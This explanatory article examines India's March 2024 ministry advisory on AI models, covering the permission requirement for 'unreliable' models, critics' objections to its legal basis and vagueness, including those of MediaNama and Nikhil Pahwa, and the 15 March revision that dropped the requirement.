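# MediaNama and Nikhil Pahwa's critique of India's March 2024 AI advisory

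## MediaNama, Nikhil Pahwa and the law on online platforms before March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent internet platforms a letter telling them to get government permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. MediaNama, an Indian outlet that reports on technology policy, and its founder, the journalist Nikhil Pahwa, were among those who objected to the letter's legal basis and vagueness. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the letter and dropped the permission requirement. The dispute continued because it concerned how far a ministry can create duties for companies by letter, and in 2026 the ministry proposed to make such letters binding.

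### MediaNama and its founder

Pahwa started MediaNama in 2008, after two years as editor of ContentSutra, a site on India's digital media business. In his curriculum vitae, Pahwa (2025) lists MediaNama's subjects as AI, payments, e-commerce, telecoms, media, speech and privacy. An undated Publishing Next profile describes its readers as decision makers in the digital industry, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors. Many of these readers would have to work out what a letter from the ministry required of them.

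Subscriptions and sponsored events each fund part of MediaNama's work. MediaNama's *Event Report* (2023) lists Salesforce, Google and Mozilla as supporters of its May 2023 conference on regulating online platforms. Google and Meta supported a discussion that August on app bans and network fees. Neither event's report gives the amounts. Companies had already been supporting MediaNama's events for some years. Newslaundry's *Regulating online news content* (2018) mentions support from STAR India, Amazon and Google for a MediaNama panel on news regulation.

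The August 2023 discussion shows how MediaNama combines reporting with hosting. India's telecom regulator was then consulting on how to regulate calling and messaging apps. MediaNama brought together lawyers and policy researchers, put the recording on YouTube and wrote up the remarks by theme. On 1 September one of its journalists e-mailed the write-up, MediaNama's *App Bans and Network Fees 2023* (2023), to the regulator as the outlet's submission. Pahwa, one of the speakers, argued against licensing apps because a telecom licence gives its holder exclusivity, while an online service has to win its customers. Other participants thought that large companies could cope with licensing but small ones might not, and start-ups made a similar complaint against the ministry in March 2024. These documents collect remarks from many speakers, so a view in one can be attributed to MediaNama only if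 Pahwa or a colleague expressed it.

Google's sponsorship is relevant because a Google product set off the dispute that came just before the first advisory. A Salesforce representative also sat on the panel about platform liability at the conference that Salesforce supported. In *Disclosure Statement*, Pahwa reports personal investments in technology start-ups and promises to stay out of editorial decisions about companies in which he holds a significant direct stake. His CV lists Zoop, a social commerce and AI company, among his investments. Recusal works well enough for an article about one company, but it does little for a government measure that affects every start-up using AI. Against these concerns, Pahwa made his name by fighting Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, later supported his events.

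That fight was the 2015 Save the Internet campaign for net neutrality, the principle that telecom operators should treat all internet traffic alike. In April the campaigners launched a website where visitors could answer the 20 questions in a consultation by the telecom regulator, and by 24 April 1.1 million Indians had sent e-mails. The campaign later opposed Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave mobile users free access to selected sites and apps. Asia Society's *Nikhil Pahwa (Class of 2019)* credits the campaign with the closure of Free Basics in India and puts the number of participants at over a million, while Pahwa puts it at over 2 million.

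In 2016 Pahwa and other volunteers from the campaign founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, which he chaired until he left in 2018. The foundation remained close to MediaNama and was a partner in both of its 2023 events, but the foundation's arguments about the 2024 advisories are its own, not Pahwa's. Pahwa had already campaigned from 2011 to 2015 on the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main statute on online services, including Section 66A, which criminalised certain online messages until the Supreme Court struck it down. He has also appeared three times before Parliament's standing committee on information technology.

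### Safe harbour and the rules beneath it

MediaNama's May 2023 conference discussed a question that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state (a junior minister) for electronics and IT, had asked the industry: "Do we really need safe harbor?" Safe harbour protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The speakers and participants wanted to keep it. Understanding what the ministry could demand in March 2024 requires tracing that protection, starting with the statute.

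The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009) defines an intermediary, "with respect to any particular electronic records", as anyone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person, or provides a service for that record. Its examples include telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. The definition applies to each record separately, so a company can be an intermediary for a video that a user uploads and a publisher for a text it writes itself.

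Section 79 of the IT Act, headed *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), exempts an intermediary from liability for third-party information if it meets certain conditions. The intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. It must also observe due diligence and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes. It loses this protection, known as safe harbour, if it conspired in or induced the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after gaining actual knowledge of it or receiving a government notice. Losing safe harbour carries no penalty of its own, but it exposes the intermediary to liability under any other law that the content breaks.

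A chatbot fits this scheme badly. Its operator supplies the model that composes the answer, so it is hard to describe the operator as passing on someone else's record without selecting or modifying it. The Internet Governance Project, commenting on the first advisory, pointed out that the government's rules for intermediaries do not expressly cover AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and thought this could lead to a court challenge. MediaNama's report of its May 2023 conference records the opposite view, that generative AI should stay under safe harbour for now because it only draws on information available to it. This view is defensible as policy but weak as a reading of Section 79, because the condition concerns what the company does to the information, not where the information came from. If a chatbot is not an intermediary, the ministry cannot use the due diligence rules against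 its maker, but the maker also has no safe harbour and is directly responsible for the output.

The due diligence duties are in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b) requires an intermediary to tell users its terms and to make "reasonable efforts" to keep eleven types of content off its service. These include obscene material, content harmful to children, copyright infringement, impersonation, deliberate misinformation, threats to the unity or security of India, computer viruses and anything that violates a law in force. None of the eleven concerns whether a company's software is tested or reliable, and the rule has no procedure for approving a product before launch.

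The ministry had tightened this rule twice. Originally, an intermediary only had to inform users that they must not post such content. An amendment in October 2022 required reasonable efforts to cause users not to post it, and another in April 2023 added efforts by the intermediary "by itself". Prateek Waghre, who headed the Internet Freedom Foundation in 2024, told the Reuters Institute for *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) that the new duty was vague and broad, and that the government had not clarified what would count as sufficient effort, although participants in its consultations had asked. An intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses its protection under Section 79, according to the text itlaw.in reproduces in *IT Rules 2021* (2021).

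*Section 87 of The Information Technology Act, 2000* allows the central government to make rules to carry out the Act by notification in the Official Gazette, including rules on the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under Section 79. A rule takes effect without a vote in Parliament, but the government must then lay it before both Houses for a total of thirty days in session. If both Houses agree, they can modify or annul the rule, though anything already done under it stays valid.

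In 2012, a member of Parliament's upper house moved to annul the intermediary rules of 2011. *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government*, by PRS Legislative Research, an independent group that studies legislation, described such motions as rare and the committees that examine rules as short of resources. PRS found that the 2011 rules relied on ill-defined terms such as "grossly harmful" and may have been *ultra vires*, meaning that they exceeded the powers granted by the Act. Critics made the same two complaints about AI regulation a dozen years later.

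An advisory has less behind it than a rule:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Procedure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the IT Act | Parliament | Both Houses pass a bill | Binding, subject to the Constitution |
| Rule, such as the IT Rules | Central government | Gazette notification under Section 87, then thirty days before Parliament | Binding if within the powers the Act gives |
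| Advisory | The ministry | A letter to companies | None of its own; it can restate duties that already exist |

The last row follows Sinha (2024), who wrote in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that advisories "have no statutory force" and merely clarify existing law. That is the better view of the law, but it understates the effect an advisory can have in practice. If a company ignores one, the ministry may treat it as breaching the underlying rule, and the company must then decide whether to risk its safe harbour to prove the ministry wrong.

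### From deepfakes to Gemini

The ministry had been using advisories in this way for some months. On 7 November 2023, a day after a faked video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread on social media, it wrote to the largest social media companies about deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Outlook Business' *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes* described the letter as a reminder of existing duties and of Section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison. The ministry had sent a similar caution in February. Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna's Fake Video* (2023) gives the deadline for removal as 36 hours and Sinha gives it as 24, probably because the IT Rules contain both limits, 36 hours after a court order or government notice and 24 hours after a complaint by the person impersonated.

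A second advisory, to all intermediaries, followed on 26 December. The ministry did not release the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), and the deepfake regulations that the senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced in November had not yet appeared in draft. Chandrasekhar's answers in Parliament in February 2024 made the advisory's contents clearer. His answer to the lower house, *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), lists nine "directions". Platforms were to remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, make it easy for users to report violations, warn users about the criminal law and refuse advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

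Most of this restated the IT Rules, and the answer ties the loss of safe harbour to non-compliance with those rules. But at least one item went further. The IT Rules require an intermediary to remind users of its terms at least once a year, while the December advisory called for reminders about prohibited content at every login. Two days later, in *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), Chandrasekhar told the upper house that the ministry was monitoring compliance both with the IT Rules and with "the direction given in the advisory", as though these were two separate obligations. So the ministry was already adding to the rules by letter before it did so for AI models, on a matter so small that it drew little attention.

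The ministry also said in its December release that it would watch how intermediaries complied in the coming weeks and follow up with formal amendments to the IT Rules or the law, Business Standard reported. At MediaNama's conference the previous May, someone had raised a related problem in cybersecurity, where companies had to piece together their duties from FAQs, briefings and informal meetings. That person suggested that the government put all of these duties in the rules.

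In late February 2024 the ministry's attention moved from what users upload to what an AI model writes. A user of the social network X posted screenshots in which Google's chatbot, Gemini, was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The South China Morning Post reported that the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not produced similar answers. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) reproduces Chandrasekhar's 23 February reply on X, which called the answers "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and of several provisions of the criminal code. Google responded that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political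 topics. Chandrasekhar answered that platforms were not exempt from the law.

The minister's legal claim was weak. His post did not specify which of the eleven types of content Gemini had produced. Misinformation is the most likely candidate, but that clause covers someone who "knowingly and intentionally" communicates it, and Gemini's answer accurately reported that critics had made an accusation. The words "by itself", added in April 2023, support his claim somewhat because they extend the duty to content that the company puts out on its own account. But he would still have had to show first that Google was acting as an intermediary when its model wrote the reply.

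An election was also approaching, with voting in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, and the government had been warning about deepfakes since the autumn. Rachael Israel and Deborshi Barat of the law firm S&R Associates, writing for Chambers, trace all the advisories to concern about deepfakes in the campaign. The Reuters Institute suggests that the Gemini incident may have been a catalyst. Both accounts are plausible, but the Gemini incident fits the permission requirement better, because the deepfake letters dealt with content already on a platform and did not ask anyone to clear a product in advance. A minister angry at a chatbot's answer has an obvious reason to want a say before the next one launches. The first March advisory, which cited the December one, came seven days after Chandrasekhar's post and seven weeks before voting began.

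## The advisory of 1 March 2024 and the objections to it

The ministry sent the first advisory to "intermediaries/platforms" on a Friday evening. It asked for immediate compliance and presented the advisory as a follow-up to the December one on deepfakes. Two clauses repeated familiar duties to keep content prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b) off their services, including when users made it with AI, and to tell users what could happen if they posted it. The other clauses dealt with AI models and their output.

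### The clauses

Paragraph 2(c) caused the most concern, according to Mondaq's *India's IT Ministry Issues Advisory on AI Products*. It applied to any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, large language model (the type behind chatbots), generative AI, software or algorithm. According to the text NDTV quoted, a company needed the government's "explicit permission" before making one available on the "Indian Internet". Read literally, "software(s) or algorithm(s)" could include a new spam filter or a shopping site's ranking formula.

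A company with permission still had to label the model with a warning that its output might be wrong or unreliable. The ministry also suggested a "consent popup" to give users the same warning. Both measures protect users who might otherwise trust a wrong answer, and neither requires the ministry to examine the model.

In another clause, the ministry told companies to ensure that their AI tools did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. This is a stricter standard than the "reasonable efforts" in the IT Rules, because a company can make reasonable efforts and still fail to prevent these harms. *Analysis* (2024), by the Indian law firm PSA, notes that OpenAI representatives had met Election Commission officials in February to discuss preventing misuse of ChatGPT in elections.

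The clause on synthetic content covered text as well as audio and video. If a service let people create or alter material that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, the intermediary had to attach a label or a permanent identifier in the metadata. The identifier had to show that the material was computer-generated and which user or intermediary it came from. This was the only AI instruction that the ministry addressed to intermediaries without mentioning platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar*.

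Companies had 15 days, until 15 March, to send the ministry an "action taken-cum-status" report. The ministry also warned of penal consequences under the IT Act and criminal law for intermediaries and for users whom they identified. PSA describes the warning as covering breaches of the IT Rules, so a company that had only launched a model without permission could argue that the warning did not apply to it, though few would want to make that argument in court.

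### Pahwa's interview with Scroll.in

In the days after the advisory, Pahwa commented in Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* on who is responsible for a chatbot's answer, the issue in Chandrasekhar's attack on Gemini. He did not discuss the ministry's authority to require permission or the advisory's wording, which lawyers and other commentators addressed.

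Pahwa said that a chatbot's output depends on the user's input, the training data, the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) and probability. He said the user, the developer and the algorithm all contribute to the answer, and nobody has yet determined who owns it. He added that a conversation with a chatbot is private. In the Gemini case, the person who posted the screenshot had made the answer public, and Pahwa wanted the law to treat that person differently from the chatbot. He warned that holding a chatbot's creator liable for output given to one user "would harm the development of publicly-usable AI in the country".

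The privacy point is good as a matter of fairness, but it does not take Gemini's answer outside Rule 3(1)(b), which also covers displaying, transmitting and storing prohibited content. Shared authorship makes liability hard to assign, but it is not a reason to excuse the developer, who is the only contributor able to change the model. Pahwa's warning is more persuasive. Chatbots produce different answers to the same question, so a developer cannot check them all in advance, and full liability for each one would be a strong reason not to offer a chatbot to the public. The ministry could not check every answer either, which may explain why it wanted control over the launch.

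### Whether the ministry had the power

Ranjana Adhikari, a partner at the law firm IndusLaw, said in The Economic Times' *Experts can't find any legal basis for government's LLM missive* that it was unclear which provision the ministry was relying on to require permission, or what it would cite to enforce the requirement. Sinha also found no law cited in the advisory that would allow the ministry to demand prior approval. But the ministry could have a power that the advisory doesn't cite, so critics have to show that the IT Act contains no such power.

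The best case for the ministry starts from PSA's observation that the advisory repeatedly cites Rule 3, which the government had the power to make. If a company releases a barely tested model that then produces unlawful content, it has arguably not made the reasonable efforts the rule requires. On this view, the ministry was only telling companies how it would interpret an existing duty, and asking for permission was one way for a company to show it had been careful.

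This works for testing but not for permission. Under a duty of reasonable efforts, the company decides what to do and a court can judge afterwards whether it did enough. A permission requirement gives the decision to the ministry before any unlawful content exists. An intermediary that falls short on due diligence loses safe harbour, which it may never notice if nobody has posted anything unlawful, whereas under a licensing system launching without permission is itself an offence. Section 79 sets conditions for an exemption and does not make it unlawful to offer an online service without the government's consent.

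Section 79 also requires intermediaries to follow guidelines that the central government prescribes, but the government prescribes them through rules, and it skipped the rule-making procedure for the advisory. This weakens any argument the ministry could make that permission was one of those guidelines. The government later used that procedure for its 2026 rules on labels and traceable metadata for AI-generated content, which turned one of the advisory's requests into a binding duty, as *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) describes. A rule requiring permission would also have needed support in the Act, and the existing IT Rules were themselves in doubt. Sinha counted 17 petitions against their constitutional validity.

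The objection on legal basis is therefore strong against the permission clause and weaker against much of the rest. PSA went through the clauses separately:

| Clause | PSA's assessment |
|---|---|
| Keep prohibited content off the service; tell users the consequences | Derives from Rule 3, so intermediaries must comply |
| Protect the electoral process | Aimed at misinformation, which Rule 3 already covers |
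| Fallibility label and consent popup | Procedural; a minimal disclaimer should be enough |
| Prevent bias | Onerous, and difficult to comply with in full |
| Metadata on synthetic content | Feasible but slow and expensive; "synthetic" needs a definition |
| Government permission | Arguably an overreach, with no process for applying |

PSA said the permission clause appeared to be an attempt to create AI licensing without support in the Act. The firm compared it with the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government but did not make them apply for a licence.

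Some lawyers did see a need for regulation. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* called ethical use of AI "the need of the hour", especially as India had no dedicated law, but acknowledged that the advisory's legal basis was uncertain. The lack of a law explains why the ministry wanted to act before an election, but it also left the ministry without a licensing power. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer and policy adviser, argued in The Economic Times that an aim as serious as election integrity instead called for "unimpeachable statutory validity", and he wanted legislation after wide public consultation.

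A more radical objection is that a chatbot is not an intermediary at all, so even the clauses restating the due diligence rules would not apply to its maker. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Scroll.in that Rule 3(1)(b) concerns third-party information. He said a chatbot learns from millions of people's opinions and then gives its own response, so it is not passing on anyone else's information. Aaron Solomon, managing partner of Solomon & Co, told The Economic Times that the Act's definition of an intermediary would not cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity AI or Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian ride-hailing company Ola.

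This view was not settled. PSA gave ChatGPT as an example of a developer's tool that is also an intermediary, but did not explain why. Waghre, of the Internet Freedom Foundation, said there was no consensus. In *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026) read the definition as covering activities performed on existing electronic records. They wrote that some AI services fit that description but that chatbots are difficult to place. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a service is an intermediary depends on what it does.

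Narendran and Solomon have the better argument about a chatbot that a company offers on its own site, because no record exists until the model writes it. Their argument is less useful to a developer whose model runs inside someone else's service. A social network that adds another company's chatbot is still an intermediary for what its users post, so the ministry can hold it to the IT Rules. PSA expected such intermediaries to pass the burden on by contract, asking developers for audits, warranties and promises to cover losses. A developer could therefore have to accept most of the duties to keep its customers, even if it doesn't meet the definition of an intermediary.

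### What a company could not know

Sinha found that no law or regulation defined "undertested" or "unreliable" and neither word had an accepted meaning in the scientific literature. He concluded that meaningful compliance was almost impossible. "Unreliable" is the harder word to interpret. Pahwa told Scroll.in that "you cannot rely on AI chatbots for accuracy or facts", and Google had conceded much the same about Gemini. Pahwa was not discussing the advisory's definitions, but if he was right, every chatbot in India counted as unreliable and needed permission, including those that millions of people were already using.

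"Bias" has a different problem, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. When Ola launched Krutrim in February 2024, its founder, Bhavish Aggarwal, posted screenshots comparing its answers with ChatGPT's. Krutrim answered that India was a country before British rule, while ChatGPT answered that it was "not a single unified country in the modern sense". Aggarwal presented the difference as a reason for India to build its own AI. The historian Aditya Mukherjee told Scroll.in that Krutrim was wrong. Under the advisory, either company could have accused the other of bias, and the ministry had given no test for deciding between them.

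Chandrasekhar had shown in November 2023 how he might use the term. After a user posted an answer in which Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, called the pro-government website OpIndia biased and unreliable, Chandrasekhar said that bias in AI platforms violated the 2021 rules. Waghre responded to such claims by saying that the rules "don't say anything about bias". He added that the government could amend them to prohibit bias, but someone would still have to work out how to detect it.

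A small company would have faced all these problems at once. Suppose six people in Pune have adapted an existing language model to answer tenants' legal questions in Hindi and Marathi, and want to put it on a website on Monday 4 March. In their tests, it answered 460 of 500 questions correctly.

A company that does not host other people's posts would first need to know whether the advisory applied to it. It may not be an intermediary. It might be a "platform", but neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines that word. PSA thought it probably meant intermediaries such as search engines and online marketplaces, and that extending it to other businesses would be open to challenge. The phrase "Indian internet" is also unclear. If the company served users in India from a rented server in Singapore, the phrase could refer to the location of the users or of the server.

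The model's score of 92% might be good enough for a tenant who wants to know the usual notice period but dangerous for one facing eviction. PSA pointed out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for deciding whether a model was reliable. The Pune company had also not built the underlying model. Aakrit Vaish, chief executive of the chatbot company Haptik, asked in The Economic Times whether the requirement covered fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that a company trains further for its own purpose. If it did, the Pune company might need permission for a model that Indians could already use in another form.

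If the founders decided to apply anyway, they would not know what to send or what procedure to follow. The ministry had given no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. The bias clause would also be hard to satisfy. PSA noted that nouns in most Indian languages have a grammatical gender, so a model can produce gendered answers where a user expects neutral ones. A Hindi chatbot that always refers to landlords in the masculine might be biased, or might just be following ordinary usage. Metadata would be a problem too, because a tenant who copies an answer into a text message leaves any hidden identifier behind.

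The company could add a warning label in an afternoon, but it would still have to choose between waiting for permission that might never arrive and launching without it, at the risk that someone in the ministry would consider its model unreliable.

The advisory's vagueness did most damage in the permission clause, where the legal basis was also weakest. Someone deciding whether to apply for permission has to know before launch whether they need it, and at that point there is no case for a court to decide. Vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" are common in law and less harmful, because courts can define them case by case and a company that has acted sensibly has a defence.

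### The ministers' replies

Chandrasekhar's first comments broadened the advisory. On Saturday 2 March he said that Google could not escape prosecution by calling Gemini a platform under trial, ThePrint reported. He advised "all platforms" to tell consumers when a model was still under trial and get their consent before deploying it. By Monday, after public criticism from start-ups, he was narrowing the advisory. In a post on X that The Wire (2024) reproduces, he wrote that it was aimed at "significant" platforms, and that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not.

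Chandrasekhar's posts would have reassured the company in Pune if the advisory had said the same thing. But its text still covered "all intermediaries or platforms", and PSA noted that a minister's posts have no statutory effect. The IT Rules define a "significant social media intermediary" as one with at least 5 million registered users in India, but Chandrasekhar did not use that term. It would have been a strange choice, because it applies to services that mainly let users interact with each other and so leaves out a chatbot such as Gemini, the product that had provoked the ministry.

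Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said that the advisory would apply to social media platforms and not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture, according to The Wire. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* reports that Pratik Desai, founder of the farming platform Kissan AI, welcomed the exemption for start-ups and asked the government to define "start-up" by revenue and number of users. By Vaishnaw's account, Desai's company was exempt whatever its size, because it worked in agriculture. The advisory mentioned neither exemption. The law firm ELP (2024) attributed the industry's uncertainty to this "series of conflicting messages".

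Chandrasekhar also defended permission as useful to companies. He wrote that asking for it, labelling the model and getting users' consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Later that day, he blamed the confusion on people who should know better. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to offer such insurance, and why start-ups should go without it. His first question is the more damaging, because safe harbour comes from Section 79, and a letter of permission from the ministry would not stop a consumer from suing or require a court to dismiss the case. Labels and consent might help a company's defence by showing that users knew the risk, but a company can use both without asking the government. The second question exposes a flaw in the policy itself, since an untested model from a small company can mislead a voter as easily as one from Google.

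Vaishnaw came closest to answering the objection on legal basis. According to The Economic Times, he said the advisory was not legally binding and described it as advice to "test your model before launching" rather than a regulatory framework. If companies were free to ignore the permission clause, the ministry needed no statutory power to write it. But the advisory asked for "explicit permission" and a report within 15 days, and ministries don't usually word optional advice that way. Chandrasekhar hinted that non-compliance could eventually bring legal and legislative consequences, according to Benzinga's *AI advisory targets big tech, not startups*.

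Lawyers advising companies had to consider that both ministers might be right. The law firm PSA accepted that the advisory might not be binding on its own, but warned that ignoring it could also breach the due diligence rules, which the ministry could enforce. It advised intermediaries of all sizes to heed the advisory until the ministry formally clarified it.

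## The revision of 15 March 2024 and what brought it about

The ministry replaced the first advisory on Friday 15 March, two weeks after sending it. The new text dropped the status reports and the permission requirement but kept most of the rest.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the original letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), with its replacement. It relies partly on the list of changes in law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*.

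| Matter | First advisory | Revised advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for "unreliable" models | Required | Dropped |
| Status report to the ministry | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning label on such models | Required, along with permission | Kept, now without permission |
| Consent popup | Suggested | Kept, or an equivalent |
| Bias and threats to elections | Services must not permit them | Kept |
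| Unlawful content | Content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Extended to other laws in force |
| Metadata on synthetic content | Traces the material to its source | Also identifies whoever alters it |
| Warning of penalties | For companies and users | Kept |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

After the revision, a company launching an unreliable model only had to label it as unreliable, so the six people in Pune with a chatbot for tenants could have put it online the same afternoon they added the warning.

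The ministry also reworded this clause. As Deccan Herald quotes it, it now refers to "users in India" instead of the unclear "Indian Internet". It also covers "further development on such models", which suggests that it includes the fine-tuned models Aakrit Vaish had asked about, though their developers now have much less to do.

The ministry asked for more metadata than before. If a user changes synthetic material, the metadata should identify that user or the computer resource that made the change, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024). Suppose one person generates a picture of a politician in one company's app, and someone else alters the face in another's. The second app would have to record its own user's identity in the file without erasing what the first app wrote. The two companies would need a common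 format, and anyone could still remove both records by taking a screenshot.

PSA pointed out that tracing the origin of messages had already caused technical difficulties for WhatsApp. It also asked whether the metadata would count as personal data, in which case companies would have privacy duties towards the people they were identifying.

Two other apparent additions matter less. Rule 3(1)(b) already prohibited anything that violates a law in force, although JSA lists the inclusion of content that is unlawful under other laws as a change. The first advisory also threatened users with prosecution "when identified", though datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes the warning of consequences for users as new.

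The revised advisory went to eight recipients, which Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter (by then called X), Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn and the Indian social network ShareChat. According to the list, Google received it for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI. The same eight had received the December and 1 March advisories. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024) reports that Adobe, Krutrim and Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of language models, did not receive it.

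This distribution does not match the text, which still addresses all intermediaries and platforms. Krutrim and Sarvam AI make the kind of model that the labelling clause describes, while Snap and ShareChat mainly host users' posts. A company outside the eight could reasonably conclude that the ministry did not have it in mind, but the wording did not exempt it.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the revision covered start-ups. Ikigai Law's *A roundtable on AI legal hurdles and policy direction for Indian entrepreneurs* says it exempted them. JSA says the revision extended the due diligence requirement from "significant" intermediaries and platforms to all of them. JSA is right that the revised text covers all of them, but so did the first advisory. The limit to significant platforms came from Chandrasekhar's posts on X, and the ministry did not add it to the revised text.

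### MediaNama's questions and the revised text

MediaNama's objections to the first advisory are clearest in its notice for a subscriber briefing call, scheduled for the afternoon of 12 March, three days before the revision. The notice, *IT Ministry's AI Advisory* (2024), announced a presentation followed by questions and debate. It names no speakers, but it links to two earlier MediaNama articles on the advisory and says that Chandrasekhar's two clarifications had "left a lot of questions unanswered".

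It then lists seven questions for the call. Two are about the law: whether the IT Act and IT Rules are sufficient to regulate AI, and whether there is "even a legal basis for this advisory". Two are about AI companies: whether it is fair to classify them as publishers, and whether they can be responsible for what their models produce. The other three are what the government means by an untested model, whether the metadata is feasible, and whether the advisory can exclude start-ups at all.

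The notice lists only questions, not any answers reached on the call, but the word "even" makes it fairly plain that MediaNama doubted the legal basis. The list also covers legal authority and vagueness, neither of which Pahwa had discussed in his interview with Scroll.in. Because the call came before the revision, it is evidence of MediaNama's objections to the first advisory, not of its view of the second.

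The revision did most to meet the objection on legal basis, because it removed the clause with the weakest support in the Act. PSA called this a "welcome relief" and read most of the new text as an explanation of duties already in Rule 3. But neither advisory cites a specific provision that authorises it. JSA also welcomed the revision but still doubted whether the ministry could enforce it. Those doubts are strongest for the clauses on bias, model labels and metadata, which call for measures that Rule 3 does not mention.

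The ministry still did not define "unreliable" or "under-tested". JSA considered this a continuing obstacle to compliance, and it is, but the consequences of a mistake are now much less serious. A company unsure whether its model is unreliable can add a label anyway and lose very little. Under the first advisory, the same uncertainty could have delayed a launch indefinitely. JSA also complained that the ministry had not specified what kind of label it would accept, and that a "consent popup" that merely informs users does not obtain their consent.

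MediaNama had asked whether the original metadata request was feasible, and the ministry responded with one that was harder to meet. The ministry left it to Chandrasekhar to address the question about start-ups in his posts.

The revision did not settle who is responsible for a chatbot's answer, the subject on which Pahwa had been most outspoken. The question remained open in November 2024, when the revised advisory was still in force. That month, the think tank Carnegie India published *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study based partly on 17 anonymous interviews. One lawyer interviewed said that the IT Act's categories of intermediary and publisher were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

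### Who moved the ministry

Most accounts attribute the retreat to criticism, but they differ on whose criticism it was. PSA attributes the revision to "public debate", and Mohanty and Sahu mention "sharp criticism". The law firm AZB & Partners points to industry in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), which begins "Presumably due to industry concerns", though "presumably" suggests the firm was inferring the cause. According to datenschutz notizen, the backlash came from the IT sector, especially start-ups.

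The evidence is strongest for start-ups and their founders. Inc42 reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "Bad move by India". Several start-ups complained that it "kills startups trying to build something in the field", as quoted by Sinha, and would leave the field to corporations able to pay for testing and approval. This complaint was hard for the government to dismiss because that same month it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to build up the country's AI industry, with an initial budget of about $1.3 billion.

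The ministers' first concessions, exemptions announced on Monday 4 March, were also aimed at these critics. The Wire wrote that Chandrasekhar had to "scramble" to clarify the advisory in response to criticism. Inc42's headline, *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*, links Vaishnaw's exemptions to the protests. Vaishnaw still defended the advisory's purpose. He said some companies had apologised for not testing their models enough, and added, "That is not right."

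Start-ups and developers then organised. Ikigai Law held a round table in Bengaluru on 5 March. The Fifth Elephant, a community of developers and data scientists, collected concerns from developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory* set out nine of these concerns, including the undefined terms, the missing application process, the burden on small companies and the uncertain legal basis. It also listed requests for the ministry to extend the deadline, consult the public, clarify the advisory officially and reconsider the compliance clause. The document was meant for the ministry, but that does not establish that officials read it or acted on it.

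Large technology companies had a more direct interest in the final text. If Chandrasekhar's posts were accurate, start-ups had been free of the permission requirement since 4 March, so the large platforms still subject to it gained most on 15 March. They may have pressed the ministry in private, but the evidence for their influence is circumstantial. The ministry also had its own reason to act, since a minister's posts could not amend the advisory. And the large companies did not oppose all regulation. Mohanty and Sahu note that Microsoft had advocated new laws for highly capable AI models and that Google favoured rules based on the risk of each use.

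Lawyers and policy analysts supplied much of the protest's argument. Sinha's critique of the legal basis appeared on 6 March, and JSA published an analysis of the first advisory the next day. Both came after the ministers had begun to retreat, so they can't explain the first concessions. But they could have influenced the decision to rewrite the text, because they showed that the ministers' clarifications had not solved the problem. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, records that the mismatch between the advisory and the minister's comments raised further questions about whom the advisory covered.

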